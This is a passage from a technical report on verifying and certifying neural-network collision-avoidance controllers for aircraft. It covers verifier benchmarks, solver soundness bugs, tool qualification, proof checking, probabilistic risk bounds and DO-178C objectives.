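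The bound in such a check limits the number of passes through a loop, not the seconds of flight. The benchmark ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 units, so no loop in a straightforward program needs more than 50 passes. The program performs about 13,000 multiplications per decision, whatever the input. CBMC and ESBMC can also check that no loop needs more passes than were unrolled. If that check succeeds too, the bounded check is complete, and its result covers every permitted input for one control cycle. It does not cover the next second of flight, for which coverage still depends on the closed-loop horizon.

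### What size of network the tools can handle

Manino and colleagues compared eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They gave each tool 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. The table shows the three tools with the most correct verdicts and PeSCo, the only tool that reported unsafe programs as safe.

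| Tool (2024 version) | Correctly "safe" | Correctly "unsafe" | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |

CBMC solved the most programs, but only 66 of its correct verdicts were proofs of safety, the kind an applicant needs. PeSCo's ten dangerous errors were all on ReLU networks. ESBMC made no errors in this comparison. The researchers all help develop ESBMC, although they say they did not change it for the study.

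Most of the successes were on small pieces of a network. The average tool was right 42% of the time on single layers with 2 to 10 values, but less than 10% of the time on complete networks. In one group of ReLU networks built from logic puzzles, ESBMC solved none with more than about 700 parameters, while each benchmark ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

The closest match to a flight controller was a group of reinforcement-learning networks for tasks such as formation flying and docking. They have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, comparable to the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 programs in this group, and the other tools solved none. Newer versions have not reliably done better. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 programs but gave ten wrong verdicts, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no wrong verdicts.

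Verifiers that treat the arithmetic as exact can handle some networks with more than a million units. One of these verifiers could therefore check the whole network, with an allowance for rounding, while a software checker examines the code of each layer for overflow and array errors.

Converting sensor readings into the network's inputs is a separate difficulty. Calculating the distance to the intruder requires a square root, and calculating the angles requires arctangents. A C program normally calls the standard mathematical library for these functions, but the results can differ between libraries, and many tools have no model of how the functions work. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one library, CBMC and Pinaka no longer gave nearly all of their earlier wrong verdicts on programs with such functions. However, CBMC reached a verdict on only 57 of these programs,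 down from 169.

Fixed-point code, which uses whole numbers to represent fractions, avoids the complications of floating-point rounding. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) replaces the floating-point operations in a network's C code with precise models of their fixed-point versions, so a software checker can analyse what a small device would run.

### Why "safe" is harder to trust than "unsafe"

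Anyone can check a counterexample by running the program on the inputs the solver found. When Manino and colleagues translated networks from an earlier competition into C, they replayed the known counterexamples for 208 properties. For two of these, no counterexample still caused a violation, so they dropped those properties. They could not check the "safe" verdicts this way and had to trust them.

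Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the annual competition for neural network verifiers has tightened its rules for replaying counterexamples. A counterexample's inputs must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on those inputs with one fixed version of a standard program. If the outputs violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to mark another tool's "safe" answer as wrong.

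A verifier's wrong "safe" answer can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such errors using networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods miss. It exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Irfan and colleagues used Marabou on the small-drone networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a competition that included a version of this test in which every property has a counterexample, so a "safe" answer probably means that the verifier has a bug.

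In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one such case. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and an early prototype had 955. These totals include missing counterexamples, so not all of the cases are necessarily false claims of safety. But nnenum is one of the two tools researchers used when they found ten ACAS Xu encounters safe, so an applicant who relied on it would need to know what caused its 58 cases.

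A bug in a verification tool can also go unnoticed for years. In the 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC, a faulty implementation of k-induction produced many false "safe" verdicts on neural network code. The developers discovered the bug only after Manino and colleagues released the first version of their benchmark. After the fix, the number of wrong verdicts on the newer benchmark fell from 295 to zero. k-induction itself is sound, so a proof of the method would not have revealed the bug.

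### Qualifying the solver

Tool qualification deals with this risk. It must provide at least as much confidence as the work the tool replaces. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises DO-330 for this purpose, and so does the FAA. AdaCore explains that DO-330 is not specific to aircraft, so each industry sets its own criteria for when it applies. For airborne software, DO-178C has three criteria, which together with the software's assurance level determine a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

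| Criterion | Possible example for a neural controller | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | A program that converts the trained network into C code | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could miss an error, and its result also justifies omitting or reducing other work | A solver whose "no violation" also replaces tests of the code | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
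| 3: the tool could miss an error, but its result replaces only the activity it automates | A solver that replaces only a manual analysis of the same requirement | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For a collision-avoidance network at Level B, a "no violation" result that replaces testing as well as analysis would therefore normally require TQL-4. At Level C, the highest level the draft joint standard covers, TQL-5 would be enough under either criterion 2 or 3. Which criterion applies depends on what counts as "other work", so an applicant should settle this with the authority before choosing a solver.

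TQL-5 mainly requires the applicant to define what the tool must do in the project and show that it does so. At TQL-4, the applicant also needs evidence about the tool's own requirements and how its developers verified them. A research solver whose developers never wrote such requirements could be expensive to qualify. The tests in *SoundnessBench* would be useful evidence at either level, but passing them would not rule out other bugs in the solver.

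Encouraged by the FAA, NASA commissioned two studies of whether qualifying formal tools was feasible, one led by Kestrel Technology and the other by Rockwell Collins. Such tools had rarely been through qualification at the time. Some formal tools for conventional code now come with the material needed for it. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* describes qualification kits for the company's analysers, including Astrée, which uses over-approximation to look for run-time errors in C programs.

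### Proofs that a simpler program can check

The applicant can avoid much of this burden if the solver produces a proof that another program checks. The applicant then qualifies the checker, which can be far simpler because it doesn't have to find the proof.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, describe how this works for Marabou. The basis is Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear constraints. If no solution exists, it is always possible to multiply the equations by suitable numbers and add them so that the result is plainly impossible. The proof consists of those multipliers. In their toy network, the output is $y = 2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 0 and 3. The query asks whether $y$ can be at least 4. Multiplying the equation $2a - b - y = 0$ by 1 is enough, because

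$$2a - b - y \;\le\; 2\cdot 1 - 0 - 4 \;=\; -2$$

and a quantity that is at most −2 cannot equal 0. The checker needs only this line of arithmetic, however long Marabou took to find the multiplier.

When the solver splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, each case needs its own proof. These cases form a tree, and the checker must confirm that none is missing. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and therefore the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of units.

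In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Marabou produced proofs for 113 queries, with more than 1.46 million final cases in total. The checker confirmed every case for 97 queries. For the other 16, at least one case failed the check, probably because of rounding inside Marabou. An applicant could not use those 16 results without further work, but would know which ones they were.

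*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove facts that a proof doesn't need. Removing them made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the solver's running time.

The checker can have bugs as well. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so it could accept a proof that exact arithmetic would reject. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement, Imarabou, in a language that lets them prove theorems about the program. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that its central step, the use of Farkas' lemma, is correct. They have proved only some of the properties needed for the rest of the program, such as complete coverage of the cases. Imarabou is also slower than the original.

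*TorchLean* (2026) applies the same principle to verifiers that work with bounds. An untrusted optimiser finds the bounds, and a checker written in the theorem prover Lean recalculates them for each part of the network. If any check fails, TorchLean reports the property as unverified. Such proofs are not yet standard practice, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

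Even a checked proof applies only to the network and property given to the solver. If an engineer exports the wrong version of the network or enters a distance in metres instead of feet, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. DO-178C requires traces between requirements, code and verification results, which are meant to catch such mistakes.

### From source code to object code

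The processor runs object code, so whether a proof about C source code holds on the aircraft also depends on the compiler. Some settings let the compiler reorder additions, keep extra digits in intermediate results, or combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Each of these can change the last digits of a score. The C language also doesn't require the standard mathematical functions to return the closest floating-point number, as Manino and colleagues note, so a library update can change results even when the source code stays the same.

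An applicant can forbid the risky settings, fix the versions of the compiler and libraries, and inspect the instructions for the few short loops that run the network. A compiler such as CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning, would provide stronger evidence. Without one, applicants normally test the object code instead of qualifying the compiler.

Those tests reveal more about the compiled code than they did about the network's behaviour, because a single input runs almost every instruction. A badly compiled loop is therefore likely to give wrong scores for almost any input. The tester can run the object code on the target processor and compare its scores, bit for bit, with the predictions of a precise model of the source code. Even a difference in the last bit would show that the compiler had changed the arithmetic. The engineer can still keep the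 proof by showing that the error remains below the $\varepsilon$ used in the closed-loop model.

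## How does a worst-case search relate to targets stated as probabilities?

Even a proof that holds for the object code establishes only that no violation exists within stated limits. Regulators judge collision-avoidance systems by the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in realistic traffic. A system can therefore meet its target despite having thousands of counterexamples, and a network proved safe within the stated limits can still miss the target.

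### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

The usual measure is the risk ratio:

$$R=\frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without it})}$$

A ratio of 5% means that, on balance, the system removes 19 of every 20 NMACs. Because the system can also cause NMACs, European analysts count these induced NMACs separately from unresolved ones, which would have happened without the system.

NMACs are too rare to count in service, so analysts simulate them with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes American models built from nine months of radar tracks. Each has two parts, one giving the probability of each starting situation and the other the probability of each change from one moment to the next. Analysts draw a starting situation, use the model to generate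 both flight paths, and simulate the encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system. If an NMAC has a probability of 10⁻⁹, this takes billions of runs, so analysts often oversample dangerous encounters and reweight the results to correct for it.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) states that more than 12 million flight hours of radar data yielded only 22,876 encounters for the safety model, few of which carried any real risk of collision. The analysts removed the effect of recorded TCAS advisories so that the model described traffic without the system. They then simulated nine million generated encounters, all with a horizontal miss distance below 500 ft, so whether an NMAC occurred depended only on altitude.

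| System | Encounters | Risk ratio | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | One aircraft equipped | About 12.5% (risk cut by a factor of 8) | Katz and colleagues |
| TCAS | Both equipped, both pilots comply | About 1.6% (a factor of 62) | Katz and colleagues |
| TCAS II version 7.1 | European airspace, all intruders | About 4.9% | EUROCONTROL |
| ACAS Xa | European airspace, all intruders | 3.7% to 4.2% | EUROCONTROL |
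| Either | European airspace, both equipped | Under 0.2% | EUROCONTROL |

When both aircraft have TCAS, the American and European risk ratios differ by a factor of eight or more. The encounters, the simulators and possibly the TCAS versions were different, so a risk ratio depends on both the system and the model used to test it.

### Targets that tolerate known failures

Europe's criteria for ACAS Xa were relative to TCAS. The research programme behind them required a risk ratio at least 5% lower than that of TCAS, and ideally 25% lower. EUROCONTROL found an improvement of 16% to 24%, depending on whether the intruder broadcasts its position, and a proposal from ICAO gives about 20%. For drones, ASTM, an American standards body, sets performance thresholds for encounters with crewed aircraft but defers those for encounters between two drones. The ASTM (2023) edition of that standard names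 ACAS sXu as its reference architecture.

Julian and colleagues reported near-collision probabilities of about 1.5 in 10,000 encounters for the ACAS Xu networks. These are not risk ratios, and converting them to risk ratios would require the near-collision probability for the same encounters without a collision-avoidance system.

ACAS Xa passed its evaluation with known faults. Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system, it induced more NMACs than TCAS did. Several occurred when one aircraft was chasing the other vertically and ACAS Xa ordered a level-off that took one aircraft through the other's altitude. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting the system, because this loss was an order of magnitude smaller than the overall gain. ACAS Xa also gave no corrective advisory in 13 of 86 very close encounters from the radar data, where the criterion allowed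 at most four. The working groups accepted that too, in exchange for fewer alerts. A bounded check would have returned "unsafe" for the induced NMACs, provided its model included those encounters, but it would not have shown that ACAS Xa was better overall than TCAS.

### What one counterexample is worth

Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and the network commands a climb at 1,500 ft/min. The ownship takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate, accelerating at $g/4$, and then holds it. If the intruder may accelerate vertically at up to $g/8$, in the worst case it follows the ownship upwards. The gap between them peaks at 39 ft after 6.2 seconds and then shrinks, so this climb cannot guarantee the required 100 ft, however early it begins.

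A solver will find that intruder, but it will not report how likely its behaviour is. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* uses a model in which, each second, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at $g/8$, accelerate downwards at $g/8$ or hold its vertical speed. Ten consecutive seconds of upward acceleration then have a probability of about 1 in 59,000. Less extreme sequences also end in an NMAC, so the total risk is higher, but it can't be calculated from a single counterexample.

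An engineer can at least search for the most probable counterexample. Katz and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failures of a simulated system. A mixed-integer solver could do something similar when each aircraft chooses from a short list of accelerations. The engineer would give each choice a weight of $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability, and have the solver minimise the total. For a fixed starting state, the violation with the smallest total is the most probable one. If even that violation has a probability of 10⁻¹², the designer may reasonably work on something else, unless there are very many others like it.

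### What a proof under narrow assumptions is worth

In the worst case, every encounter outside a proof's assumptions ends in an NMAC, so

$$R\;\le\;\frac{P(\text{encounter outside the assumptions})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

As an invented example, if 10% of the encounters in a model would end in an NMAC without the system, and the proof covers 99% of all encounters, the guaranteed risk ratio is at most 10%, about twice the European figure for TCAS. To guarantee 4%, the proof would have to cover 99.6% of encounters.

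An encounter model could show what share of traffic meets every condition of a published proof, such as a straight-flying intruder and a pilot who responds as expected. That share may well be small. The inequality is pessimistic because a sensible controller avoids many NMACs outside the conditions of its proof, but simulation or another kind of analysis is needed to show how many.

### Separating avoidable from unavoidable violations

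A fair check leaves out starting states from which no controller could avoid an NMAC. Katz and colleagues plot a simplified version of the ACAS X table in which the best action in one such region is to issue no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would prevent the collision.

The engineer can calculate such states from the equations of motion, working backwards from the NMAC region:

$$L_0=\text{NMAC states}$$

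$$L_{i+1}=L_i\cup\{\,s : \text{under every advisory, some permitted motion leads from } s \text{ into } L_i\,\}$$

From any state outside $L_N$, an NMAC can be avoided for $N$ steps by adjusting the advisories each second to what the intruder does. A check that starts only from those states tests the controller fairly, because any real violation it finds was avoidable. Genin and colleagues computed essentially $L_N$ for their simplified game. The calculation does not involve the network, so the result remains valid after retraining.

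The exclusion must apply only to starting states, because the check is meant to find cases where the network steers the aircraft into the set from outside. The engineer can count entering the set as the violation, which exposes the error several seconds before the NMAC.

The pilot model also affects whether a state is avoidable. A pilot who responds immediately and accelerates at $g/4$ into a 1,500 ft/min climb gains 100 ft in 5.6 seconds. The standard ICAO pilot in the European simulations takes 5 seconds to react to a first advisory, so the same gain takes 10.6 seconds. If two level aircraft at the same altitude are 8 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and the intruder stays level, only the pilot who responds immediately can escape with that climb. An applicant who assumes a slow pilot when choosing the starting states and a fast one when running the check would make the controller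 look better than it is.

With a hostile intruder, the excluded set may grow so large that little remains to check. The engineer can then run a weaker test by fixing the intruder's motion from the counterexample and using a solver to check whether any sequence of advisories would have avoided the violation. The nine VerticalCAS advisories allow 3.5 billion sequences over ten seconds, but the query contains no network and the solver need not try them one by one. If no sequence works, the violation was unavoidable. Even if one does, the controller may not be at fault, because its inputs did not determine which way the intruder would go.

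Replaying the same intruder without advisories shows whether the system induced the NMAC. Induced NMACs deserve attention first, because the European criteria allow no increase in induced risk.

Excluding states from which no controller could prevent an NMAC helps an engineer judge the network, but it doesn't change the risk ratio. Those NMACs still count in the numerator, so any estimate of the system's performance must include those states.

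### Model checking with probabilities

The 2021 study *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* partly connects worst-case search to probabilistic targets by assigning a probability to each aircraft motion and computing an upper bound on the chance of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The study applies this method to nine VerticalCAS networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs.

Like Julian and Kochenderfer's method, this one uses cells and ReluVal, but it adapts the cell sizes to the network. It begins with one cell that covers the whole input space and splits any cell in which ReluVal finds more than one possible advisory, down to a minimum size. The resulting cells are small along the boundaries between advisories and large where the advisory doesn't change. To reduce the number of calls to ReluVal, the method first runs the network at each cell's corners. If two corners give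 different advisories, the cell needs splitting anyway, and the corners show in which direction. The full problem took 11 minutes with this method, compared with an estimated four and a half hours with a uniform grid.

The cells then become the states of a Markov decision process. In the design of ACAS X, dynamic programming looks for the best advisory in each state. Here it looks for the worst advisory that the network might give:

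$$\bar P(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\;\sum_i p_i\,\max_{c'\in C_i(a)}\bar P(c')$$

$A_c$ is the set of advisories that ReluVal could not rule out in cell $c$. Each $i$ is one combination of accelerations, with probability $p_i$, and $C_i(a)$ contains every cell the aircraft could reach from some point in $c$ under that combination and advisory $a$. Cells that overlap the NMAC region have $\bar P=1$. Both maximisations can only raise the result, so $\bar P(c)$ is never below the true probability in the model.

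Suppose the network might advise either a climb or a descent in a cell, and that three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After a climb, the worst cells reached under these outcomes have bounds of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, for a weighted average of 0.11. After a descent, the bounds are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2, for a weighted average of 0.08. The original cell receives the larger average, 0.11, even if the network advises a climb in only a tiny part of the cell.

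The pilot model is deliberately pessimistic. The ownship responds to the previous second's advisory and, if that was an alert, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The check is still bounded, because the countdown to the loss of horizontal separation starts at 40 seconds, but it returns a probability instead of a yes or no.

The first bounds were useless because the program assigned every point in a cell the worst outcome possible anywhere in that cell. To fix this, the team tried splitting a cell further whenever its possible successors had very different bounds. They did this on a smaller problem, in which the intruder always descends at 90 ft/s.

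| Splitting during the calculation | Cells | Time | Highest bound 40 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| If successors differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| If they differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| If they differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| The same, and if advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

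The networks and the aircraft were the same in every row. A high bound may therefore mean only that the cells are too coarse.

Solving the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. With both aircraft level 40 seconds before losing horizontal separation, the probability of an NMAC is at most 0.0473. The highest bound for any starting state is 0.0605, with the intruder about 660 ft below the ownship and both descending steeply. The team also estimated the probability for the lookup table and ran 1,000 simulations from various states. In the cases they plot, the estimates and simulations gave somewhat lower values with the same pattern, so the bounds appear reasonably tight. The calculation also revealed a mistake in the limits used to generate the networks, which the team says might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

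A bound of 6% is weak for a last layer of protection, but it describes the worst starting state under a clumsy pilot, whereas a risk ratio averages over realistic traffic. An applicant could narrow the difference by weighting each starting cell with its probability $w_c$ in an encounter model:

$$P(\text{NMAC})\;\le\;\sum_c w_c\,\bar P(c)$$

The accelerations would need the same treatment. The 2021 model draws a new acceleration every second, independently of the last, whereas in encounter models fitted to radar data each moment depends on the one before. Including that dependence would add variables to every cell, and in the worst case the computation the method requires grows exponentially with the number of variables.

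### From one encounter to a flight hour

Safety targets for an airspace usually concern collisions per flight hour. Three factors connect them to a result about encounters:

$$\text{collisions per flight hour}=\lambda\,p\,m$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of encounters per flight hour in which the aircraft lose horizontal separation, $p$ is the probability that such an encounter becomes an NMAC despite the system, and $m$ is the probability that an NMAC is an actual collision. Katz and colleagues put $m$ below 0.1.

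For illustration only, let $\lambda$ be 10⁻⁵, or one such encounter in 100,000 hours. With $p=0.0605$ and $m=0.1$, the rate is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, or one collision in about 17 million flight hours. Jet transports now have about one in 650 million. To guarantee that rate with the same $\lambda$ and $m$, the bound on $p$ would have to fall to about 0.0015, a fortieth of its present value. (The limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic equipment failures is a separate requirement.)

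A formal check can contribute only to $p$, and it still needs the probabilities of starting states, sensor errors and pilot responses from other sources. The other two factors come from traffic data and the dimensions of aircraft, and can matter more than the controller. American general aviation has a mid-air collision about once in 4 million flight hours, about 160 times the jet rate, partly because it flies by visual procedures near busy airports and few of its aircraft have collision-avoidance equipment. New kinds of aircraft may have no traffic data yet, so analysts rely on expert judgement.

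The value of $p$ also depends on risks that even a perfect proof about the network would not reduce, such as pilots who ignore their advisories or electronics that fail. When both aircraft are equipped, EUROCONTROL considers the remaining risk from the logic very low compared with these other risks.

The same arithmetic can be reversed to set the target. NASA derives the risk ratio required of an uncrewed aircraft's system from the frequency of encounters, the risk of collision without the system and the airspace's intended level of safety. In the illustration, suppose a tenth of the encounters would become NMACs without a system. The unprotected rate is then 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁷ collisions per flight hour. If the authority wants no more than 5 × 10⁻⁹, the required risk ratio is 5%. If traffic growth then doubles the frequency of such encounters, the requirement tightens to 2.5%, even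 though the network and every proof about it have not changed.

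## Which certification objectives can a bounded result support?

A risk ratio describes how the whole collision-avoidance system performs in the traffic it encounters. The applicant must also meet many narrower objectives, each concerning one development product, such as the requirements, the trained network or the compiled code. Reviewers judge evidence against a particular objective, so an applicant with a bounded result must decide which objectives it supports and what other evidence each one needs. NASA (2024) similarly identifies the evidence needed to assure machine-learned components in aircraft.

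Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have published a position on proofs that cover only a fixed number of steps. The assessments in the table are therefore inferences from each objective's requirements, and an authority could judge differently.

| Objective | What a bounded result shows | What it leaves open | What must be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation of requirements | Requirements that conflict or that no controller could meet | Requirements that nobody wrote | Simulation with an encounter model; review by pilots and other experts |
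| Compliance with requirements | A violation, or none within $k$ steps | Every later step, if the requirement has no time limit | A justified horizon or an inductive proof |
| Robustness to abnormal inputs | Safety under every modelled fault for $k$ steps | Faults outside the model | Fault-injection tests; monitoring of the inputs |
| Absence of unintended behaviour | Absence of the behaviours the engineer listed, for $k$ steps | All other behaviours | Comparison with the table where one exists; run-time assurance |
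| Model stability and generalisation (EASA) | The effect of small input errors over $k$ steps | Average performance in real traffic | Single-decision checks over the whole domain; statistical tests on independent data |
| Verification of object code | Nothing directly, but it supplies test cases with predicted results | Compiler, timing, memory and hardware errors | Tests on the target computer; an analysis of rounding |

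### What the DO-333 case studies cover

In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples of DO-333, the formal methods supplement. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies formal methods to a dual-channel flight guidance system, which generates steering commands for an aircraft. It uses theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which over-approximates the values a program can compute. The studies focus on evidence for the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C. Cofer and Miller caution that the material is "not intended to represent a complete certification effort".

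Applicants can use these studies as a guide to how model-checking evidence should look, but the studies help less with justifying the horizon. The part of a flight guidance system that selects its mode, such as holding an altitude or following a heading, has a finite number of states. A model checker can in principle cover them all, so nobody has to explain why the search stopped where it did. The search has no such natural stopping point when a network steers an aircraft through continuous space. In NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies*, Rockwell Collins later worked through a trial qualification of Kind 2, a model checker that combines bounded search with k-induction and can therefore prove some requirements for runs of any length.

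### Checking the requirements themselves

Validation establishes that the requirements are right, regardless of the controller. A counterexample sometimes exposes a bad requirement instead of a bad controller. While searching for faults in a network, Julian and colleagues found that in some states a network could pass their test only by switching between "climb" and "descend" at one exact point. They proposed a fairer test, which is a validation result.

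A solver can also check whether requirements conflict before anyone has trained a network. The engineer fixes a starting state and an intruder's path, leaves the advisories free, and asks the solver for a sequence of advisories that meets every requirement. Suppose one requirement forbids an NMAC and another forbids a second reversal. If no sequence satisfies both, the requirements conflict in that encounter, and retraining the network cannot resolve the conflict.

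Mistakes in the assumptions are more dangerous, because they can make a bad controller pass. Suppose an engineer fixes the speeds of two aircraft on the same course at 200 and 185 ft/s, but elsewhere in the model requires a closing speed of at least 31.25 ft/s. The aircraft close at 15 ft/s, so no encounter meets both conditions. The formula is then unsatisfiable at every depth, and the solver reports "no violation" even for a controller that never issues an advisory. The engineer can catch this by deleting the safety requirement from the formula and asking the solver for any run of $k$ steps. If the solver can't find one, the earlier result is not evidence that the controller is safe.

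This test detects contradictions but not assumptions that are too narrow. A solver also cannot detect a missing requirement, such as a limit on unnecessary alerts. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists completeness of requirements as an open assurance problem for machine learning. Simulated traffic and trials with pilots are more likely to reveal a missing requirement, because people can object to behaviour that breaks no written rule.

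### Requirements with and without a time limit

One confirmed counterexample is enough to show that a design does not comply with a requirement that must always hold, even if further searches find no others. To confirm it, the engineer needs to replay it on the real controller and check that its starting state and motions are permitted.

A result of "no violation" is harder to use, and its value depends on how the requirement mentions time. Take an invented requirement that the system must not command a turn in the opposite direction within five seconds of starting a turn. The solver looks for

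$$\mathrm{start}(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{4}T(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{opposite}(s_i)$$

where $\mathrm{start}(s_0)$ means that the system has just begun a turn and $\mathrm{opposite}(s_i)$ means that it now commands the other direction. If $s_0$ can be any state in the operational design domain, with any permitted controller memory, an unsatisfiable formula settles the matter. Every turn in every encounter begins in some state that the solver considered, so the requirement holds for as long as the aircraft remain in the domain. Five steps are enough even for an encounter that lasts an hour.

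The same five-second limit gives no such guarantee if the check begins only at encounter entry. A 20-step check from there covers only turns that begin by step 15, so it would miss a system that first reverses too soon after a turn that begins at step 30. An applicant who claims full compliance with a time-limited requirement should therefore run the check from every state in which the clock could start, and accept some false alarms from states that never occur.

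The requirement "no NMAC" has no time limit, so a bounded result supports it only if the applicant can justify the horizon or add an inductive proof. The applicant could instead rewrite the requirement as "no NMAC within 40 seconds of detection", which a 40-step check might prove completely. The applicant would still have to show the authority that 40 seconds is enough, but under the validation objective rather than the compliance objective.

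There is also a mismatch of level, because DO-178C concerns a software item while an NMAC involves two aircraft, their sensors and perhaps a pilot. Clavière and colleagues argue that developers usually cannot turn system requirements into a correct and complete specification for the network, because its specification is a set of examples. Even with a complete specification, training would not guarantee that the network met it. They therefore seek evidence about the whole system, without requirements for the individual items.

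On that view, a closed-loop check is most naturally treated as system verification under ARP4754B. It does not automatically satisfy the DO-178C objectives for the software that runs the network. A control envelope like the one Teuber and colleagues use could connect the two levels, because it gives the network one exact requirement, which is to choose an action the envelope permits. Where a proven envelope exists, checking the network against it would probably fit the structure of the standards better than one large closed-loop proof.

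### Abnormal inputs

Cofer uses "robustness" to mean a learned model's response to inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain, and compares these inputs with the abnormal inputs in DO-178C tests. An engineer can include such inputs in a bounded check by widening the start set or adding faults to the model being checked.

A frozen track is a simple example. Let $x_t$ be the true input at second $t$ and $\hat x_t$ the input that the network receives. A binary variable $f_t$ equals 1 if the sensor repeats its last value:

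$$\hat x_t=\begin{cases}x_t & \text{if } f_t=0\\ \hat x_{t-1} & \text{if } f_t=1\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{20} f_t\le 3$$

The limit allows at most three frozen seconds in a 20-second encounter, which gives 1,351 possible patterns. A tester could run all of these for one encounter, but the solver covers them for every starting geometry in the model, including a three-second freeze just as the aircraft converge. If they close head-on at 1,300 ft/s, the network then receives a distance 3,900 ft too large.

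The three-second limit on how long the track can freeze needs support from sensor data. If the model allowed the track to freeze for the whole encounter, the solver would find a near mid-air collision for any controller, and the result would provide no information about the network.

A bounded result doesn't cover faults that the engineer didn't model. The tracking software might report one aircraft as two, swap the intruder's left and right, or pass on a value that isn't a number, which a model built from real numbers cannot represent. The applicant would still need to inject such faults into the running software and monitor its inputs. Cofer's toolbox for trustworthy machine learning includes monitors for inputs unlike the training data. With only five inputs, a collision-avoidance network could also use simpler checks on each value's range and its change since the previous second.

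### Behaviour nobody asked for

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA lists ensuring "robustness and absence of 'unintended behaviour'" among the main challenges for machine learning. Unintended behaviour is difficult to check for with a solver because someone must first describe the behaviour.

Cofer describes a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. He and two colleagues used the network verifier Marabou to search for conditions in which the network could turn a safe encounter into an unsafe one. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turned the ownship away, as expected. When an intruder approached from ahead at the minimum distance, it did not. The team found this because they had written a property about oncoming traffic. Neither check would have detected pointless turns in empty airspace.

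"Unintended behaviour" has no single agreed meaning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA uses the term for a model's output on inputs outside the operational design domain. Cofer also applies it to failures inside the domain, such as a wrong output between two training points. A bounded check that starts from the whole domain and never leaves it would address some unintended behaviour in Cofer's sense, but none in the FAA's. An applicant should therefore agree on the definition before designing the check.

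Cofer is fairly optimistic about small networks. He proposes allowing functions up to Level A if the network has only a few well-defined numerical inputs with known limits. The applicant would follow a full learning assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He names ACAS Xu as a candidate and writes that "we may actually be able to demonstrate absence of unintended functionality". This was a 2023 industry proposal, and both EASA's initial policy and the draft joint standard still do not extend to Levels A and B.

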